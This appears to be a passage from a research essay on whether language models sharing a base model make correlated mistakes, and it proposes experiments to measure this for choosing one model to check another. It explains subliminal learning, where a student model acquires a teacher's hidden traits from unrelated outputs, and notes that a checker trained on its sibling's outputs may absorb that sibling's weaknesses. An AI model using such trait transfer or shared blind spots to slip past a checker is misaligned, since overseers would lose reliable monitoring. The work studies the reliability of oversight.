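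If two responses take 400 and 500 bytes separately and 750 bytes together, the distance is (750 − 400)/500 = 0.70. Responses can also seem similar only because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict.

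Tieman and Markou then compared this distance with how often two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance, on ten benchmarks. Models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. With accuracy and the similarity of the responses' meanings held fixed, the average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95 percent interval across benchmarks of −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks. They also calculated an interval for each benchmark by resampling whole models, which accounts for each model's appearance in many pairs, and only four of the ten intervals excluded zero.

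Difference in meaning did not help predict shared failures when used without the compression distance. With accuracy held fixed, its correlation with shared failures was −0.019 (interval −0.108 to 0.070). Removing character frequencies was also essential. Without that step, models that were further apart shared slightly more failures, with a correlation of 0.101.

A correlation of −0.216 is a weak basis for choosing a particular checker, since it accounts for less than 5 percent of the remaining variation in rank. The difference is easier to see at the extremes, where chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike.

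The study provides little evidence about siblings, so the relationship applies, at best, to models in general. Its 38 models form 703 pairs, and Tieman and Markou call 700 of them non-sibling pairs, which leaves only three. They don't define the term, and the 38 entries are deployed configurations, including two of GPT-5.6 Terra, so a sibling pair might even be one model with different settings.

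The compression distance also measures outputs. Tieman and Markou say it estimates differences in the processes that generate the text, but they caution that it does not recover what happens inside the models. Two models could write alike because they have similar features, post-training examples or sampling settings. The result therefore shows that one kind of behaviour can predict another, which is useful to a developer but is not evidence that shared features cause shared errors.

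### Traits that pass between siblings

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's traits, such as a fine-tuned preference for one kind of answer, by training on outputs unrelated to those traits. Yang and Park say this happens only when the teacher and student share a base model, and they consider their own results consistent with that. Their poor models came from different pretraining runs than the good one, and training them to imitate its predictions did not give them its ability to generalise.

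A calculation with small training steps shows why a common base model could matter. Suppose the base model has weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires a trait by taking one step that reduces some loss $L$:

$$\Delta_T = -\eta\, \nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student also starts at $\theta_0$, and trains to match the teacher's output on an unrelated input $x$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the output for a small change in the weights. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, so a training step of size $\epsilon$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

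$$\Delta_S = \epsilon\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

The resulting change in the student's loss on the teacher's original task is

$$\nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \leq 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's trait even though the input is unrelated, unless the teacher's new training had no effect on its output for $x$. In that case $J\Delta_T$ is zero, so the student has nothing to learn and does not move.

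This argument fails in two places when the teacher and student have different base models. The difference between their outputs comes largely from their separate pretraining, so it no longer isolates the trait. Their weights also have different roles, so a change that produces the same output on $x$ need not produce the same behaviour elsewhere. The calculation doesn't rule out all transfer between unrelated models, but it gives no reason to expect it. It also covers only small steps, while real fine-tuning takes many.

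This is a causal effect of common ancestry, but it affects how siblings respond to training. The student acquires the trait because it trains on the teacher's outputs. When two companies separately fine-tune the same base model, neither model trains on the other's outputs. The trait may also have nothing to do with accuracy, and even a student that copied a tendency to make mistakes might make them on different questions.

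The same reasoning suggests that siblings should change in similar ways when they receive the same training signal, which fits the very high correlation between siblings in Chang and colleagues' study. It gives no reason to expect similar changes when their training signals differ. The most direct implication for a developer who wants one sibling to check another is to avoid training the checker on the other model's outputs, because their common base model may make it easier for the checker to learn the weaknesses it is supposed to catch.

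## What experiment would settle how correlated siblings' mistakes are?

The existing studies are hard to combine because each held something important fixed. Chang and colleagues repeated pretraining on the same data, but they report correlations only between models with the same post-training data. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same two instruction datasets, but the base models differed in design and pretraining data. Huang and Cai compared siblings with different post-training but had no models from a second pretraining run.

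A crossed experiment would fill these gaps by fine-tuning every base model on every dataset. For example, researchers could start with ten separate pretraining runs on the same data and fine-tune each base model separately on four datasets, with two random seeds per dataset, to get 80 models. If every model answered the same 2,000 questions 20 times, there would be 3.2 million answers. This is feasible for small models, since Chang and colleagues collected nearly 19 million.

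### Why vary the run, the data and the seed?

Repeating the pretraining provides the baseline for the ancestry gap. The runs need to be separate from the start. It would be cheaper to train one network partway and then continue it several times, but the resulting base models would be too similar. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this in small models that predict text one character at a time. Their measure of disagreement is how much the prediction error falls when they pool several models' predictions. If the models share the first fraction $s$ of their training, the share of disagreement that they lose, compared with fully separate runs, is about

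$$0.857\, s^{0.445}$$

Sharing half the training removes about 63 percent of the disagreement, and sharing only the first tenth removes about 31 percent. Using such models as the baseline would probably make its error correlation too high and the ancestry gap look too small.

The experiment should vary the fine-tuning data because most siblings in use learn from different examples. Each base model must be fine-tuned separately on every dataset. If one base model learned only from medical records and another only from legal documents, researchers could not separate the effect of ancestry from the effect of the data. The datasets should be about the same size, and each should include the same few examples of the answer format, so that no model fails only because it answers in the wrong format.

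The experiment should also use the same training method for every dataset. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that pairs of models trained further from the same checkpoint with LoRA disagreed two to four times less than pairs trained by updating all the weights. If LoRA were used with one dataset but not another, a difference caused by the method could be mistaken for an effect of the data.

Repeating each fine-tuning with a new seed shows how much siblings differ by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test in which only the seed changed. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that studies usually quote. Without a second seed, a researcher could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the fine-tuning data. Researchers also need repeated answers from each model to correct the correlations for sampling noise.

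### A worked example

Let $v_{ibds}$ be the failure rate on item $i$ of the model with base model $b$, fine-tuning data $d$ and seed $s$. We can split it into parts:

$$v_{ibds} = m_{bds} + \alpha_i + \beta_{ib} + \gamma_{id} + \delta_{ibd} + \varepsilon_{ibds}$$

Here $m_{bds}$ is the model's average failure rate, which does not affect correlations over items. The other parts vary by item. The variances below are invented and add up to 1.

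| Part | What it represents | Variance (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Item, $\alpha_i$ | Difficulty for all the models | 0.50 |
| Item-by-base, $\beta_{ib}$ | Difficulty for all descendants of one base model | 0.20 |
| Item-by-data, $\gamma_{id}$ | Difficulty for all models with the same fine-tuning data | 0.15 |
| Three-way, $\delta_{ibd}$ | Difficulty for one combination of base model and data | 0.05 |
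| Remainder, $\varepsilon_{ibds}$ | Differences between fine-tuning seeds | 0.10 |

If the parts are independent and sampling noise has been removed, the correlation between two models is the sum of the variances of the parts they share.

| Pair of models | Pairs among the 80 models | Shared variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base, same data | 40 | 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 | 0.90 |
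| Same base only | 240 | 0.50 + 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Same data only | 720 | 0.50 + 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 2,160 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ancestry gap is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 for models with the same fine-tuning data and 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 for models with different data. The second gap applies when two companies fine-tune the same base model for different jobs. In this example, a developer looking for a checker would reduce the correlation slightly more by changing the base model than by changing the data, and most by changing both. The correlation would still be 0.50 after both changes, because the same items would be hard for both models.

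The gap of 0.173 that Chang and colleagues found combines the item-by-base and three-way parts, and we don't know how much each contributes. Siblings fine-tuned on different data would keep the whole gap if it is all item-by-base, but would be no more alike than models from separate runs if it is all three-way. Chang and colleagues have already trained twelve models from three base models, two sets of safety data and two seeds. Correlating siblings across the two sets could give a first indication. However, the rest of the post-training data was the same, so we would learn little about siblings trained for different jobs.

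### How certain would the result be?

The 2,160 pairs that share neither base nor data come from only ten base models, so adding questions or fine-tuning seeds cannot show how much the result would change with ten different pretraining runs.

*The MultiBERTs* introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for estimating the uncertainty that comes from the choice of both pretraining runs and test questions. It resamples the runs and questions with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results reflects both sources of uncertainty. The supporting proof covers averages such as accuracy, so researchers should test the method on simulated data before relying on it for correlations.

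They would also have to handle repeated runs, because two copies of the same run in a draw cannot count as separate runs in the baseline. With three runs, one draw in nine would be a single run repeated three times, leaving no baseline. With ten runs, this would almost never happen.

*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues, 2024) proposes another way to judge how many training runs are enough. The method compares the overall distribution of models' output scores, which is more informative than comparing accuracy but cannot replace comparing the models question by question.

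### Do the shared features cause the shared errors?

A large item-by-base interaction could still come from the readouts that siblings inherit rather than their shared internal features, so researchers would have to alter the models to find the cause.

One experiment is to exchange siblings' readouts, meaning their later layers. Suppose siblings A and B both miss 100 questions that a third sibling, C, answers correctly. Researchers could run these questions through A's earlier layers and pass the activations to C's later layers, then do the same with B's activations. If C's readout misses most of the questions in both cases, the errors come from the activations that A and B produce, which supports the claim that shared features cause the shared errors. If it answers most of them correctly, A's and B's activations contained the necessary information but their own later layers didn't use it,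 which counts against the claim.

The exchanged parts may not fit, since C's later layers learned to work with C's earlier ones. Researchers should also test the combined models on questions that A, B and C all answer correctly. If the combined models miss many of these, their failures on the other 100 are weak evidence. A small connecting layer could improve the fit, but researchers should train it on ordinary text, because a layer trained on the test questions might learn to correct the errors itself. Researchers should also repeat the exchange at several depths, since an early exchange replaces much more of the computation than a late one.

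Another test is to suppress a shared feature in both siblings. Researchers would choose the feature using half the questions and test it on the other half, so that a chance match would not mislead them. The claim that shared features imply correlated errors gains support if both siblings correct many of their shared errors, keep most of their right answers, and end up with errors about as correlated as those of models from separate training runs. It loses support if the shared errors remain, or if suppressing a random direction works just as well.

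Researchers should also suppress the corresponding feature in descendants of the other base models. If this removes just as many shared errors, the feature makes items harder for models in general and does not explain why siblings share more errors.

Suppression can also damage other functions, which can lower the correlation without correcting any errors. Suppose two siblings each miss 200 of 1,000 questions, 100 of them in common, so the error correlation (phi) is 0.375. If suppression corrects nothing and turns a random tenth of each model's right answers into wrong ones, phi falls to about 0.24, even though the siblings still share all 100 original errors. Researchers therefore need to report both the new correlation and the number of errors that disappear.

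To test whether a missing feature causes shared errors, researchers could instead add the feature. They could find questions that descendants of one base model nearly always miss and descendants of another usually get right. They could then train the first base model to match the second's activations, as Yang and Park did, and repeat the fine-tuning. If the new descendants answer these questions correctly and the item-by-base part shrinks, the missing feature probably caused the shared errors. If the errors persist even though the activations now contain the feature, something else must be causing them.

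An experiment by Yang and Park suggests this can work where ordinary fine-tuning fails. They pretrained models on data that never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere, so the models learned two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing relations did not produce useful generalisation in any of 25 attempts, but copying the activations of a model with a single map did. The method also helped in a real language model, Pythia-410M, in 22 of 24 settings that used deep layers.

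Even if this test succeeded, it would not show which feature mattered, because copying a whole layer transfers many at once. Maintaining the pull during fine-tuning, as Yang and Park did, also changes the fine-tuning, so a fair control would apply the same pull towards the weaker model's own original activations.

### Which questions should the models answer?

Every question needs a checked answer key. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) calculated how success on each question correlates with models' overall scores. A negative correlation means that better models tend to do worse on that question, which might indicate a wrong key. But the three school mathematics questions with the lowest correlations in their study all have correct keys, so people still have to check. The checkers should not see the models' answers, since several models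 agreeing on a wrong answer could persuade them that it is right.

Researchers should not delete every question with a low or negative value, because the experiment needs the questions that only one base model's descendants miss, and those may have low values too.

Some questions should be unlike the training data, since earlier experiments found that siblings can agree on familiar inputs and differ on unusual ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between models could be several times higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs. They also used web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the pretraining data. Questions written after all the models' training data was collected would do the same here. Results for familiar and unfamiliar questions should appear separately, because an average could hide a large ancestry gap in one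 group.

The test should also include open-ended tasks with many steps, such as fixing a program, where one error changes the model's later inputs. Suppose two siblings each make an error on 5 percent of steps, with a phi of 0.5 between their errors on the same step, and any error makes the task fail. If the steps are otherwise independent, each sibling fails 40 percent of ten-step tasks, and both fail 27 percent, compared with 16 percent if their errors were independent. That 27 percent consists of 19 percent in which their first errors occur at the same step and 8 percent in which they occur at different steps.

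Recording only the final result would treat all of these as the same kind of shared failure. Researchers could instead run each task in two ways. In one, each model would continue from its own earlier work, as it would in practice. In the other, every model would receive the same earlier work and produce only the next step.

Questions also need to be hard enough to produce errors, but not so hard that models guess. Large current models need tasks that they still often fail, while small models need easier questions. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), models with up to 410 million parameters did no better than chance on four of the eight multiple-choice tests.

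The question format matters too. Madaan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens. These models averaged only 26 percent on MMLU when they had to choose a letter from four options, but 37 percent when the test compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. A pilot with models outside the experiment could identify suitable questions and formats without selecting for the correlations that researchers want to measure.

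The experiment could record the probability each model gives to the correct answer, as well as whether its answer is right. Madaan and colleagues found that probability scores had a much higher signal-to-noise ratio than right-or-wrong scores. They define this ratio as the average score divided by its variation between runs, which overstates the advantage because a score that barely varies can have a high ratio without being informative. Even on the letter version of MMLU, where the models were guessing, the ratio was 52 for right-or-wrong scores and 348 for probability scores.

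### Which models already exist, and what would larger ones cost?

Researchers could run much of this experiment on public base models.

| Collection | Parameters | Pretraining runs on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion, in 14 sizes | 3 for each of 25 data recipes |
| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 at each size |
| MultiBERTs | about 110 million | 25 |

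*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) is the best starting point for tasks that require written answers. It reports that its one-billion-parameter models do better than trivially on nine of ten standard tests. All three runs of each recipe are complete at that size, but at smaller sizes the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned computation. Three runs of one recipe are too few for a precise result, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment on several recipes and combine the results.

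PolyPythias has enough runs for the design with 80 models, although its models are weaker. Different runs' answers had a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.5 on two of the easier tests, so the runs clearly differ. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training error and unusual accuracy. Researchers should decide in advance whether to include them, because a faulty run could inflate the ancestry gap.

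The MultiBERTs have the most runs and are suited to classification, but they cannot write open-ended answers. Each run took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips.

For larger models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, from the open research project Marin, describes the public Delphi collection, which includes runs with multiple random seeds at three large computing budgets. The collection's largest model has 25 billion parameters. Marin predicted that model's final loss to within 0.2 percent from much smaller models, but a loss forecast does not identify which questions a model will miss.

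Repeating pretraining at 7 billion parameters is expensive but possible. Madaan and colleagues did it ten times, with each run using 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,000 A100-hours per run and 150,000 in total. The runs differed only in their starting weights, but this may be enough for a baseline, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that also changing the data order increased disagreement by only about 4 percent. As of 2025, the ten models were not public.

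A run of that length may also be too short for some tests. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its score on the letter version of MMLU jumped only after about 800 billion tokens. If a 7-billion-parameter model needed as many tokens, each run would take nearly 60,000 A100-hours.

Larger models are still worth testing because the ancestry gap could change with size. Trends that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to public base models imply that disagreement between models falls by 20 to 32 percent as models grow from 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also estimate that the rest of the avoidable prediction error falls faster, so differences between runs may account for a growing share of the errors. That estimate depends on how much error no model could avoid, which is uncertain. It also concerns next-word prediction before fine-tuning.

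### What could developers of closed models publish?

Developers of large closed models could contribute without releasing weights. For each question, they could publish the result of every repeated run of each model, with a code identifying any wrong answer. They would also need to state which models share a base model, which share fine-tuning data and which differ only in their seed. They could give the base models and datasets neutral labels such as "base 1" and "data 2".

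Chang and colleagues' data release is a useful precedent. It labels every prompt but identifies prompts only by number and source, and it omits the models' responses. An independent evaluator could supply new questions and keep them private.

Few developers would repeat the pretraining of their largest model just for this experiment. Results from several fine-tuned versions of one large base model could show how much differences in fine-tuning make siblings' mistakes diverge, but they couldn't show the ancestry gap. To measure that gap, developers could repeat the pretraining of a smaller model and publish the same results for its descendants.

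Some developers may object that outsiders could use the failure patterns to work out which of their products share a base model, as Chang and colleagues did with their own models. But that information would be useful to customers who want one model to check another.
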